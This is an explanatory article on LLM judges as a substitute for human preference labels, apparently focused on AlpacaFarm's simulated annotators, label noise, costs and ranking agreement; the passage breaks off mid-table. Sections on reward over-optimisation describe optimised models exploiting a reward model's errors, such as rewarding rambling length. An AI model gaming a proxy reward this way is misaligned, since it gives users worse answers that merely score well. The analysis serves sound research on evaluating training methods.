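# LLM judges and simulated preferences as a substitute for human feedback

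## What human feedback is and what a simulated judgement replaces

In work on large language models (LLMs), human feedback is information from people about which of a model's answers they prefer. Companies use it to train chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers use it to measure how good the finished systems are. It usually takes the form of a pairwise comparison, in which a person reads an instruction and two answers and marks the better one. Since 2023, researchers have often used another language model to make these comparisons. A model used this way is called an LLM judge, and a choice it makes in place of a human annotator is a simulated preference. How well a simulated preference can replace a human choice depends on what the human choice was for.

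### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

Developers start with a model trained to predict text and fine-tune it on example answers until it follows instructions reasonably well. Imitating examples has limits, because a request such as explaining inflation to a child has no single correct answer to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) also point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So developers sample two answers from the model for each of several thousand instructions, and annotators pick one from each pair.

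These choices are awkward to train on directly. They record that one answer beat another, with no measure of how much better it was, and they cover only the answers that somebody compared. Developers therefore commonly fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, links scores to choices. If two answers to the same instruction have scores r₁ and r₂, then

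P(annotator picks answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives answer 1 a 73% chance, a two-point lead 88%, and a three-point lead 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these chances.

Engineers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P(chosen answer wins). This is about 0.13 when the model scores the chosen answer two points above the other, and about 2.13 when it scores it two points below, so confident mistakes affect the adjustment most. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in practice, the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Engineers usually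 go through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

The last step is to optimise the language model for a higher reward. The reward model only estimates what people like, so a language model optimised hard enough against it will drift towards answers that score well but read badly. Over-optimisation begins when quality starts to fall as the score keeps rising. To limit this, developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities over answers have moved from the starting model's.

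Three methods recur in the literature. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers to each instruction and returns the one with the highest reward score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that has the model generate answers, scores them with the reward model and shifts the model towards the high-scoring ones in small steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline.

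To check whether this worked, developers often measure the win rate, which is the share of instructions on which annotators prefer the system's answer to a fixed reference model's. Because the reference stays the same, researchers can compare two systems even if annotators never judged their answers side by side.

People therefore enter the process twice, first to label the training data and then to grade the results. A simulated judgement replaces little of the process at either point. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) treats the human choice as a random draw from a distribution, p_human, that depends on the instruction and the two answers. The choice is random because annotators differ and the same annotator may choose differently on another day. The simulator draws from a different distribution, p_sim, while the reward model, the optimiser and the win-rate calculation stay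 the same.

### Why researchers replace people

The obvious reason to replace human judgements with simulated ones is cost. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $3,000, once, to label 10,000 training instructions, and then $242 for every model they wanted to evaluate on 805 instructions. Because the second charge recurs, trying forty settings of a method would cost nearly $10,000 in grading. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that one comparison of two summaries costs about $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from GPT-4, excluding the cost of training annotators and setting up the model. For 2026, Lambert gives $1 or more for a human preference, sometimes above $10, and less than a cent for one from a frontier model. The two estimates cover different kinds of work, but the gap has widened from roughly elevenfold to a hundredfold or more.

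Human feedback is also slow to collect. According to Lambert, a typical contract for preference data lasts six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The first weeks are spent calibrating the instructions, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. Work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, must be booked weeks ahead. Delay also makes the labels less useful, because comparisons help most when the answers come from a recent version of the model in training, and by week six the version that wrote them may be out of date.

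Results from human evaluations are also hard to reproduce. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), a report from a project in which laboratories reran published human evaluations, describes the problem as widespread and points to vague criteria, too little training for annotators and badly chosen panels. Another laboratory can at least rerun the same LLM judge if the model and prompt are fixed.

That is an advantage in consistency, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more comparisons tends to average out the noise but does not remove the bias.

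### Simulation, training labels and evaluation

Researchers use a model's judgement for three different jobs, and a judge that suits one of them can be a poor choice for another.

One use of simulated judgements is to simulate an experiment that somebody would later run with people. The main example is AlpacaFarm, which simulates crowdworkers for research on training methods. It is meant to help developers find out cheaply which methods and settings work, so they can spend their budget for human feedback on those. The simulated annotators therefore have to resemble people in their inconsistency as well as their preferences, so Dubois and colleagues add random errors to the annotators' choices.

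Simulated judgements can also replace people as the source of training labels, with no plan to collect human labels later. The standard example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In the first stage, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles, the constitution, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. In the second stage, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. These choices train a reward model, which is then used for reinforcement learning as usual. Developers don't add random errors to make the labels look human, because what matters is how well the trained model turns out.

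The last use of human feedback is to evaluate finished systems. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) regarded human evaluation as the gold standard but called it "exceptionally slow and costly", and studied strong models such as GPT-4 as a surrogate. The judge's verdict here goes to a reader who wants to know which system is better.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a position paper on LLM judges, uses different categories: performance evaluation, model enhancement and data construction. It has no separate category for simulated experiments, which are easy to confuse with label replacement because both end in a trained model.

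### How common LLM judges have become

The best count of LLM judge use comes from *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, in which Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 papers on language generation from four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of papers used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation, down from 51%. The researchers used language models to extract these figures. On a sample of 110 papers, the extracted labels for whether a paper used a judge matched those of human readers about 95% of the time.

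After adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to also include a human evaluation. But only 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge reported checking it against human judgements. Such checks are even rarer in research on how well language models estimate their own uncertainty. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) covers 67 papers in this area. Of these, 61 used an automated judge of some kind, including 26 that used an LLM to decide whether an answer was correct. Only 14 of the 61 had validated their judge against people.

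The use of AI feedback in training is harder to measure, because the leading companies do not publish how they train their models. Lambert describes AI feedback as a default method in training after the initial text-prediction stage, and NVIDIA has reported mixing human preferences with feedback from language models. Since late 2024, developers have also used judges in new kinds of training, in which a model writes a checklist for each instruction and a judge scores answers against it. Yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know how much current models rely on each source. Lambert expects evaluation to remain a much larger use than training, since far more people evaluate models than train them.

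### Three questions about a judge's accuracy

A judge can agree with people in at least three senses. It can pick the same answer as people on single comparisons. Raw agreement, the share of comparisons where the two picks match, measures this. It can also rank whole systems in the same order as people do, which system-level correlation measures. Or it can predict what one particular person would choose.

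An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Systems A and B each respond to ten instructions. A panel of people and two LLM judges vote on every pair of responses.

| Instruction | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | B |
| 2 | A | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | B |
| 4 | A | A | B |
| 5 | A | A | A |
| 6 | A | A | A |
| 7 | A | A | A |
| 8 | B | A | B |
| 9 | B | A | B |
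| 10 | B | B | B |
| Wins for A | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Agreement with people | – | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Both judges are wrong on four comparisons out of ten, so they have the same raw agreement with people, which is little better than guessing. Judge 1 still gives A the same seven wins that people did, because two of its errors favour A and two favour B. All four of Judge 2's errors favour B, so it picks the wrong system as the better one.

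The cancellation in Judge 1's column is tidier than real data would be, but the principle is general. Suppose people prefer A on a share p of instructions, and a judge reverses their choice at random with probability e. The judge will then favour A on an expected share of

1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

With p at 70% and e at 40%, that is 54%. A's lead over an even split has shrunk from 20 points to 4, though A still leads in expectation whenever e is below one half. Detecting so small a lead takes many instructions. The standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten instructions, which is much larger than the lead, and under 2 with 805. Random mistakes therefore make an evaluation less sensitive, but a researcher can compensate by using more instructions. Adding instructions would not correct Judge 2's result if its errors kept favouring B.

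AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators matched the majority vote of three people on only 65% of comparisons, while another person matched it on 66%. Yet the simulator's ranking of training methods had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, where 1 means an identical order.

A judge can agree with a panel and rank systems correctly but still fail to predict what one reader wants. The "People" column is a pooled vote, and the Bradley–Terry formula pools choices in the same way. Liu and colleagues note that its standard form assumes all annotators share one underlying preference and has no term for who is choosing. A reader who likes short answers might happen to make the same ten choices as Judge 2. Judge 2 would then match her on all ten comparisons, while Judge 1, which ranked the systems as the panel did, would match her on six. To predict her choices other than by coincidence, a judge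 would need some information about her, which researchers usually supply as a persona, a description of the user in the judge's prompt.

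## How AlpacaFarm simulates human annotators

To build and check AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, Dubois and colleagues needed instructions, pairs of answers to them, and people to judge the answers.

### The instructions and the answers

The instructions come from Alpaca, an earlier Stanford chatbot. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 52,000 instructions with example answers. People wrote only 175 seed pairs, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (Davinci003) used to generate the 52,000 for less than $500.

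Dubois and colleagues set 10,000 of these instructions aside for future work and divided the other 42,000 into four parts:

- 10,000 with example answers, to teach the starting model to follow instructions
- 10,000 for collecting preferences
- 20,000 without labels, which methods such as PPO use as practice instructions
- 2,000 for tuning and checking

AlpacaFarm fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the first part of the data, then used it to generate two answers to each instruction in the second. It sampled at temperature 1.0, which means drawing words with the model's own probabilities, so the two answers usually differed, though some pairs shown to crowdworkers differed only in punctuation. Crowdworkers and simulated annotators both judged answers from this model to the same 10,000 instructions, so researchers could run a training method once on human labels and once on simulated ones, with little else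 changed.

### Thirteen prompts in place of a crowd

Dubois and colleagues started with the simplest simulated annotator, a single GPT-4 prompt containing a guideline for good answers, a few worked examples and the pair of answers to judge. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but it was far too consistent. It nearly always made the same choice when given the same pair again, whereas two crowdworkers often disagree.

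AlpacaFarm uses a pool of 13 simulated annotators and picks one at random to judge each pair of responses. Five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003. Within each group, the prompts differ in the number of worked examples, in how many pairs the model judges at once, and in whether it replies in plain text or in JSON, a structured data format. Two of the GPT-4 prompts state an explicit preference, one for long answers and one for short ones. All 13 annotators sample at temperature 1.0, so the same annotator can choose differently from one run to the next.

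Some of the variation comes from engineering constraints. Worked examples make prompts long and GPT-4 was expensive, so the GPT-4 annotators judge up to five pairs per request to spread the cost. ChatGPT was harder to use because it often declined to choose, even when told to, and gave replies such as "Neither is better, this depends on personal preferences". Dubois and colleagues found they could remedy this by lowering the probability of words like "Neither" and "Both", or by asking for a JSON object with a short explanation and a true-or-false field for whether the first answer won.

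The pool of 13 annotators is less varied than its size suggests. Dubois and colleagues compared every pair of annotators and found that their choices clustered by underlying model, which accounted for more of the disagreement than the prompt did. The annotators were developed at different stages of the project, not sampled from any population, and none of the prompts describes a particular kind of person. The pool imitates how much people in a crowd disagree, but not who disagrees with whom.

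The simulated annotators tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so each one receives the two answers in random order. The tendency remains, but it no longer helps one side. If an annotator picks the first answer regardless of content on 10% of pairs, random ordering makes those choices random, and half of them will match what the annotator would have chosen on the merits. The other half are random errors, which affect 5% of all pairs.

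The annotators also favour answers from their own underlying model. This matters little for the training pairs, because the same LLaMA model wrote both answers. It matters more in evaluation, because Davinci003 supplies the reference answers and powers four of the 13 annotators. Dubois and colleagues trained all their methods on the same data, so they expect any bias towards the reference answers to affect each method similarly.

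Nobody can now rerun the original pool of simulated annotators. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, the March 2023 version of ChatGPT's model in September 2024, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 in March 2026. The prompts and collected labels are still public, but a laboratory that wants new judgements has to run the prompts on newer models and check the results against people again.

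### The 25% label flip

The pool reproduces disagreement between annotators. Dubois and colleagues use a cruder method to reproduce the inconsistency of a single annotator. They reverse a random 25% of the pool's choices whenever it labels training data.

If an annotator agrees with the human majority with probability a, and a flip happens with probability q, the two still agree after the flip in two cases. Either they agreed and no flip happened, or they disagreed and the flip reversed the mistake. So

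agreement after flipping = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

With a at 65% and q at 25%, this is 48.75% + 8.75% = 57.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the flip cuts the annotator's margin over guessing from 15 points to 7.5.

Dubois and colleagues implemented the flip by picking a random half of the training pairs and labeling each with a coin toss instead of consulting the annotator. A fair coin contradicts the annotator half the time, so this reverses a quarter of all the labels on average. The result is equivalent to having the annotator label every pair and then flipping that share at random, but they pay a model to judge only half of the pairs, which halves both the cost and the waiting time.

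The flip only makes sense if the noise is wanted, though, because it makes a preference more expensive to detect. The number of labels needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin means about four times as many labels at half the price each, or about twice the total cost.

The flips also change what a reward model can learn. Suppose every annotator in the pool would always choose answer 1 of some pair. Without flips, the Bradley–Terry fit keeps improving as the gap between the two scores widens, because the predicted chance of answer 1 winning can always move closer to 100%. With flips, answer 1 wins at most 75% of the time, and the best-fitting gap is ln(0.75/0.25), about 1.1 points. As a result, the score gaps for clear wins and moderate wins end up much closer together.

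Real annotators probably change their minds mostly on close calls, whereas the simulation reverses a quarter of all labels, including those where one answer is plainly useless. Dubois and colleagues tried rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and kept the smallest at which the simulation reproduced the over-optimisation they had seen with human labels. They therefore tuned the rate to give a known result, and did not measure how often a crowdworker reverses an earlier choice.

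### The crowdworkers

The human labels came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. To screen applicants, the five student authors of the AlpacaFarm paper labelled a shared set of pairs generated by an older model, OPT 6B, and picked 25 on which most of them agreed. These became a qualification test. Of 34 people who took it, Dubois and colleagues kept the 16 who agreed with the authors' labels more than 70% of the time. (The paper's limitations section speaks of 13 crowdworkers and does not account for the difference.)

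Workers received written guidelines to consider whether each answer was helpful, natural and accurate, and which one they liked better aesthetically. The final decision was left to their own judgement and preference. They could mark an answer as better or slightly better, and chose "slightly better" about 18% of the time. Both count equally as wins in the experiments.

Workers earned $0.25 per pair, with a median of $21 an hour. With overheads, 1,000 judgements cost about $300. *AlpacaEval*, an automatic evaluator, grew out of the project and shares several of its authors. Its documentation (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a judgement typically took about 37 seconds, which isn't long for checking facts in two answers, and that the workers often favoured style over factual accuracy.

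The screening test removes nearly all people who click at random. Passing requires more than 70% on 25 questions, or at least 18 matches, which a random clicker would reach only about 2% of the time. But the test also removes careful readers who like different things. Someone who agrees with the authors on 65% of such pairs would fail about seven times in ten. So the annotators who were told to give their own preferences had already been selected for preferences resembling those of five Stanford students.

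During the main annotation, Dubois and colleagues compared each worker's choices with GPT-4's. One worker agreed with GPT-4 only about 50% of the time, far less than the others, so they dropped this worker and deleted the labels. This may well have been justified, since careless clicking would produce 50% agreement. But GPT-4 powers part of the simulator, so they were using the simulator's own model to help select the people it would be tested against. Removing one worker out of 16 can't have changed the results much, but any change can only have made GPT-4 look more human.

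The "humans" in AlpacaFarm's agreement figures are a small group chosen for a particular taste. Dubois and colleagues warn that their results are specific to this annotator pool. The choice of pool can matter a good deal for single judgements. *Whose Gold?* (2026) measures LLM judges against separate populations of annotators and reports large disagreement between those populations on individual items. It also reports that small leaderboards hide this disagreement.

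### Three cost ratios

AlpacaFarm's simulated labels are 25, 45 or 50 times cheaper than human ones, depending on the comparison. Dubois and colleagues paid $300 for 1,000 human judgements and $12 for 1,000 from the full simulated pool, a ratio of 25. The training labels cost $6 per 1,000, a ratio of 50, because coin tosses replace half of the judgements.

The ratio of 45 is for a whole experiment. In the published version of the paper, Dubois and colleagues give the cost as $3,150 with human feedback and $70 with simulation. Simulating 10,000 training labels at $6 per 1,000 costs $60, and evaluating one model on 805 instructions at $12 per 1,000 adds about $10, for a total of about $70. The same calculation for human annotators gives $3,242, slightly more than the published figure.

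A factor of two in the 50-fold saving therefore comes from replacing half of the labels with random ones, which would also halve the cost of using crowdworkers. A 25-fold saving is the fairer estimate of how much less a model's judgement costs than a person's.

### How closely the pool matches people

To compare the pool with people, the researchers collected four human labels for each of about 650 comparisons between some model's answer and Davinci003's, according to *AlpacaEval*'s documentation. They hid one label, took the majority of the other three, and checked whether the hidden label matched. They did this for each of the four labels and averaged the results to measure how often a typical person agrees with a majority of other people. They checked a simulated annotator's choices against the same majorities.

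On this measure, AlpacaFarm reports 66% agreement for a held-out person and 65% for the simulator, with the 13-annotator pool judging without the flip. The best single GPT-4 prompt reaches 68%. With about 650 comparisons, each rate has a sampling error of up to two points, so their order means little. Each comparison sets a model's answer against Davinci003's, but the two answers in a training pair come from one model and are likely to be harder to tell apart. Agreement on training pairs could therefore well be lower, for both people and simulators.

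Dubois and colleagues use two measures, which they call variance and bias, to distinguish an erratic annotator from one who reliably prefers the wrong thing. Agreement alone can't do this. Neither measure is quite the textbook quantity of that name.

Variance is the chance that one judgement differs from the majority of three others from the same source. For people, the source is the group of workers, so variance is one minus their agreement rate. Their 66% agreement with the majority of other workers implies a variance of about 0.34, and the paper gives 0.35. For the simulator, each judgement comes from a new random draw from the pool.

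| Annotator | Agreement with human majority | Variance | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 65% | 0.10 | 92 to 8 |
| Pool without flip (evaluation) | 65% | 0.26 | 80 to 20 |
| Crowdworkers | 66% | 0.35 | 73 to 27 |
| Pool with 25% flip (training) | 57.5% (calculated) | 0.43 | 65 to 35 |

The last column converts the variance into a split of the annotators' judgements, under the simplifying assumption that every pair divides the annotators in the same proportion. A variance of 0.26 then corresponds to an 80–20 split in favour of the more popular answer. Flipping 25% of the judgements changes the split to 65–35, which implies a variance of 0.43. Dubois and colleagues measured the same value, so the assumption seems reasonably accurate.

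The crowdworkers' variance falls between those of the two versions of the pool. By the same arithmetic, a flip rate of about 12% would have matched it. A rate of 17.5% would have raised the pool's variance to about 0.39, above the crowdworkers', but the simulation did not show over-optimisation at that rate. The training pool had to be noisier than the crowdworkers before it produced over-optimisation as their labels did, so random inconsistency is probably not the whole reason human labels lead to over-optimisation. Dubois and colleagues claim only that it is part of the reason.

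The GPT-4 annotator has a variance of 0.10 even though it ran at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most probable reply. The variance presumably comes from the random order of the two answers and from the other pairs in the same request.

Bias is the share of comparisons on which the majority of four simulated judgements differs from the majority of four human ones. Human annotators have zero bias by definition. The evaluation pool has a bias of 0.38, the training pool 0.35 and one of the best GPT-4 prompts 0.33. These figures are rough because four votes can split two and two, and the method probably overstates the bias, according to *AlpacaEval*'s documentation. The training pool's lower figure is most likely due to chance, since the flip should, if anything, make its majorities less accurate.

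Even so, the bias shows that a 65% match and a 66% match can have different causes. Crowdworkers depart from the majority because of ordinary disagreement within the crowd. The pool's judgements vary less than the crowd's but often favour a different answer, and collecting more of them would not correct this.

Dubois and colleagues also compared the preferences of human and simulated annotators. When one answer was longer, people chose it 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. When only one answer contained a list, people chose it 69% of the time and the simulated annotators 63%. Dubois and colleagues take this to suggest that models trained in the simulator will develop habits similar to those of models trained on human labels.

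Matching rates are fairly weak evidence for that, because two annotators can prefer longer answers equally often but on different pairs. If one picks the longer answer 62% of the time and the other 64%, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will agree on only 53% of pairs. The human figures also depend on how they are calculated. *AlpacaEval*'s documentation reports that people prefer the longer answer 64% of the time, counting only pairs that differ by more than 30 characters, and prefer lists 61% of the time. By that figure for lists, the pool would like them slightly more than people do, rather than less.

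In the documentation, the team also doubts that these preferences are real human biases and suggests they may result from how it collected its labels. That seems plausible, because the crowdworkers were paid by the pair and spent about half a minute on each. The simulator should reproduce the preferences either way, good or bad, because its purpose is to predict what an experiment with these crowdworkers would show.

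### When inconsistency is useful

The same reasoning explains why anyone would add errors to labels on purpose. If the simulated labels are cleaner than human ones, the reward model learns them too easily, and a researcher will conclude that developers can optimise against it for much longer than they can against one trained on human labels. A method designed to cope with noisy labels would also show no advantage in a simulator without noise.

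An evaluator, by contrast, is used to determine which system's answers are better, and random errors only make it less sensitive. With a quarter of the verdicts reversed, a researcher would need over 3,000 instructions instead of 805 to measure the gap between two systems equally well. Dubois and colleagues therefore use the same 13 annotators for evaluation, but without randomly reversing any verdicts.

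They kept the variation within the pool, but the team later decided that this was a drawback too. By default, *AlpacaEval* uses a single prompt without the deliberate noise, and its documentation recommends evaluators with a variance below about 0.2 so that others can reproduce the results. Users who want to simulate a crowd can turn the pool and the 25% flip back on.

Consistent labels are also better for developers who want to train a model on simulated feedback and release it without collecting human labels. Dubois and colleagues tried this with PPO, starting from a model with a 44% win rate against Davinci003 in human evaluation. Training on the noisy pool's labels left the win rate at 43%, while using labels from the single, consistent GPT-4 prompt raised it to 50%.

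## Which AlpacaFarm results carried over to human feedback

Dubois and colleagues ran the same training methods with simulated feedback and with human feedback, to test whether a method that does well in simulation also does well when people supply the labels and grade the results. This test matters more than agreement on single judgements, which was only a preliminary check.

### The same methods, trained and graded twice

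In the simulated run, AlpacaFarm trained each method on labels from the noisy pool, then measured each method's win rate against Davinci003 using the pool without the 25% flip. In the human run, crowdworkers supplied the labels and graded the outputs. Both runs started from the same LLaMA 7B model, which had undergone supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples (SFT 10k in the table).

The methods included PPO, best-of-n sampling with 1,024 answers per instruction, and two simpler ones, expert iteration and Binary FeedME. Expert iteration picks the highest-scoring of many sampled answers, as best-of-n does, then fine-tunes the model on these picks. Binary FeedME uses no reward model and fine-tunes on the answer the annotator preferred in each pair. For comparison, the researchers also graded the original LLaMA 7B, SFT 52k (LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca examples), and three OpenAI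 models.

| System | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT 52k | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT 10k | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3 | 6.5 |

The standard errors are at most 1.8 percentage points. The two columns differ in both the training labels and the graders for PPO, best-of-1024, expert iteration and Binary FeedME, and only in the graders for the other six systems.

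### How much a correlation of 0.98 can show

The headline result is a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the two columns. Spearman's measure ignores the win rates themselves and compares only ranks. If d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The two rankings differ only in two swaps of neighbours, PPO with ChatGPT and SFT 10k with SFT 52k. Each of these four systems moves by one rank, so Σd² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/990 = 0.976.

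Some of this success was easy, since GPT-4 obviously gives better answers than the original LLaMA. Without LLaMA and the three OpenAI models, six systems remain, with one pair ranked in the opposite order, and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943. Dubois and colleagues also report this figure, rounded to 0.94.

The rank correlation of 0.94 is unlikely to be luck, since only six of the 720 possible orders of six systems are within one neighbouring swap of the human order. But SFT 10k and SFT 52k never used preference labels, so they provide no evidence about training on simulated ones. The other four methods came out in the same order in both runs, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so the evidence is decent but limited.

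Small differences in the simulated win rates could also have changed the ranking. In simulation, SFT 10k beat Binary FeedME by 0.1 points, and reversing their order would have made the correlation for the six systems 0.83. PPO's simulated lead over best-of-1024 was 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.5 if the two errors are independent. The simulator therefore ranked the right method first, but the lead was too small to distinguish it from the second. DPO tied with PPO at 46.8% in simulation, and the paper gives no human result for DPO.

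Two more methods, Quark and binary reward conditioning, did badly during development, so the researchers left them out of the human evaluation. Developers would use a simulator the same way in practice, and doing so saves money. But the correlation then covers only methods that did well enough in simulation to be kept, so this test would not have found a method that fails in simulation but works with human feedback.

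Developers also care about the size of an improvement. PPO gained 10.1 points over SFT 10k in simulation and 10.8 with people. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation but only 1.4 with people, and Binary FeedME appeared to do no harm in simulation but lost 6.4 points with people. Each gain or loss has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so some of the discrepancy between simulation and people is probably due to chance.

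The simulation also wrongly suggested that none of the trained models had caught up with Davinci003. No LLaMA-based model reached a 50% win rate against Davinci003 in simulation, but people preferred PPO's answers 55% of the time. Counting Davinci003 as an eleventh system, with a win rate of 50% by definition, would lower the correlation to 0.95.

### ChatGPT's short answers

Simulated annotators put ChatGPT 14.6 points ahead of PPO in win rate, while people put PPO 2.2 points ahead, which is close to a tie. This swap is the largest win-rate disagreement in the table, but it counts as a small error in a rank correlation.

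In the human evaluation, the seven-billion-parameter PPO model trained on human feedback surprisingly matched ChatGPT. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to answer length. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters so that they would fit in the simulated annotators' prompts. Its answers averaged 333 characters, while the PPO model's averaged 683 after 40 training steps. Crowdworkers and simulated annotators both tend to prefer longer answers. On AlpacaEval, which uses a slightly different simulated annotator, ChatGPT without the limit had a win rate of 89%, compared with 44% for PPO.

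The limit can explain why people liked PPO so much, but not why the simulated ratings differed from theirs, since both groups saw the same short ChatGPT answers and both preferred longer ones. The ratings may differ because the simulated annotators favour answers from their own underlying models. Nine of the 13 run on GPT-4 or ChatGPT, and the pool rated those two systems 9.2 and 8.5 points higher than people did, the two largest such differences. Dubois and colleagues expected this bias to affect their own methods equally, but that argument doesn't extend to OpenAI's models. They didn't test whether the bias explains the difference, and it's also possible that the simulated annotators detected mistakes that hurried crowdworkers missed.

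SFT 10k, which had the smaller training set, scored 3.6 points higher than SFT 52k with human judges and 2.5 points lower with the simulator. This disagreement matters less because neither gap is large compared with its standard error.

### Instructions from real users

A ranking could also fail to carry over if the test instructions differ from what users ask. The 805 evaluation instructions come from five public test sets, including 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant and 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Dubois and colleagues could not publish the requests people had typed into a public demo of Alpaca, so they mixed the five sets to resemble those requests.

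To check its mixture of evaluation instructions, AlpacaFarm compared it with 200 instructions from the demo's records, leaving out any that contained personal information, were toxic or unsafe, or asked about the chatbot itself. Simulated annotators graded the same systems on both sets. The win rates on the two sets were closely correlated (r² = 0.97), so a straight-line fit from one set accounts for 97% of the variation in the other.

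This correlation is good evidence that the public instructions can stand in for simple demo requests. It adds no evidence that the simulated annotators agree with people, because people didn't grade the demo answers. The systems ranged from the original LLaMA to GPT-4, and such a wide spread in quality makes a high r² easier to get.

### Why more optimisation can make a model worse

AlpacaFarm was also supposed to reproduce over-optimisation, which is simplest to explain with best-of-n sampling. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus some error. Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers mostly selects for quality, but choosing the highest-scoring of a thousand also selects for unusually large errors in the answer's favour.

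Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of any gain in score that is real equals

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and the reward model's errors have equal variances, quality rises half as much as the score. Quality falls only if the errors get worse in unusual answers. For instance, a reward model might learn from answers of ordinary length that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to answers that ramble.

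The fall does occur in their experiments. They measured the distance d from the starting model as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and found that the true reward under best-of-n sampling followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance.

### Human, noisy and consistent labels compared

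Dubois and colleagues looked for this rise and fall with three kinds of labels, varying the number of PPO steps and the number of answers sampled for best-of-n and expert iteration. Win rates rose and then fell when people supplied the labels and did the grading, and the same happened with the noisy simulator. In both cases PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps, and best-of-n peaked at an n of around 16.

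When the single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the labels and the grades, the decline disappeared and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, the opposite of the human result. A developer who relied on this simulator would have picked the wrong method and optimised it for too long, even though the GPT-4 prompt agrees with people as often as the pool does.

To find out what caused the difference, the researchers separated the two sources of variation, the pool of 13 annotators and the random flips. They trained reward models on labels from the pool and from the GPT-4 prompt, with and without flips, and used each for best-of-n sampling. Without flips, win rates kept rising with n for both. With flips, both showed signs of over-optimisation, more strongly for the pool. The flips therefore accounted for most of the difference, and the varied prompts in the pool added comparatively little.

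Over-optimisation grew fairly steadily as the flip rate rose from 0% to 17.5%, 25% and 35%. Dubois and colleagues chose 25% because it was the lowest of these rates to produce the effect, so the match with human feedback is partly fitted and can't count as a successful prediction. The PPO result is somewhat better evidence because the comparison of flip rates used only best-of-n.

Another weakness of the GPT-4 comparison is that GPT-4 graded the models trained on its own labels. Any trait that GPT-4 rates more highly than people do would therefore count as quality in this experiment. The curve might have turned down earlier with human graders.

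Over-optimisation can also occur without noisy labels. Gao and colleagues replaced people with a fixed "gold" reward model of six billion parameters and always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these consistent labels and still saw over-optimisation. Larger reward models and more data reduced it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing.

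Later results on AlpacaFarm's own data fit this. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that over-optimisation began earlier with 20,000 AlpacaFarm comparisons than with a larger dataset, and the researchers attribute this to a less accurate reward model. Random label flips can make a reward model inaccurate, but so can too little data or too small a model. AlpacaFarm might well have produced a similar curve with fewer but clean labels, so reproducing the human curve doesn't show how much of the over-optimisation comes from inconsistent annotators.

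### A faithful simulator trained a worse model

Dubois and colleagues set the two PPO models trained on simulated labels beside models trained on human ones. People graded them all.

| Model | Source of labels | Human win rate (%) |
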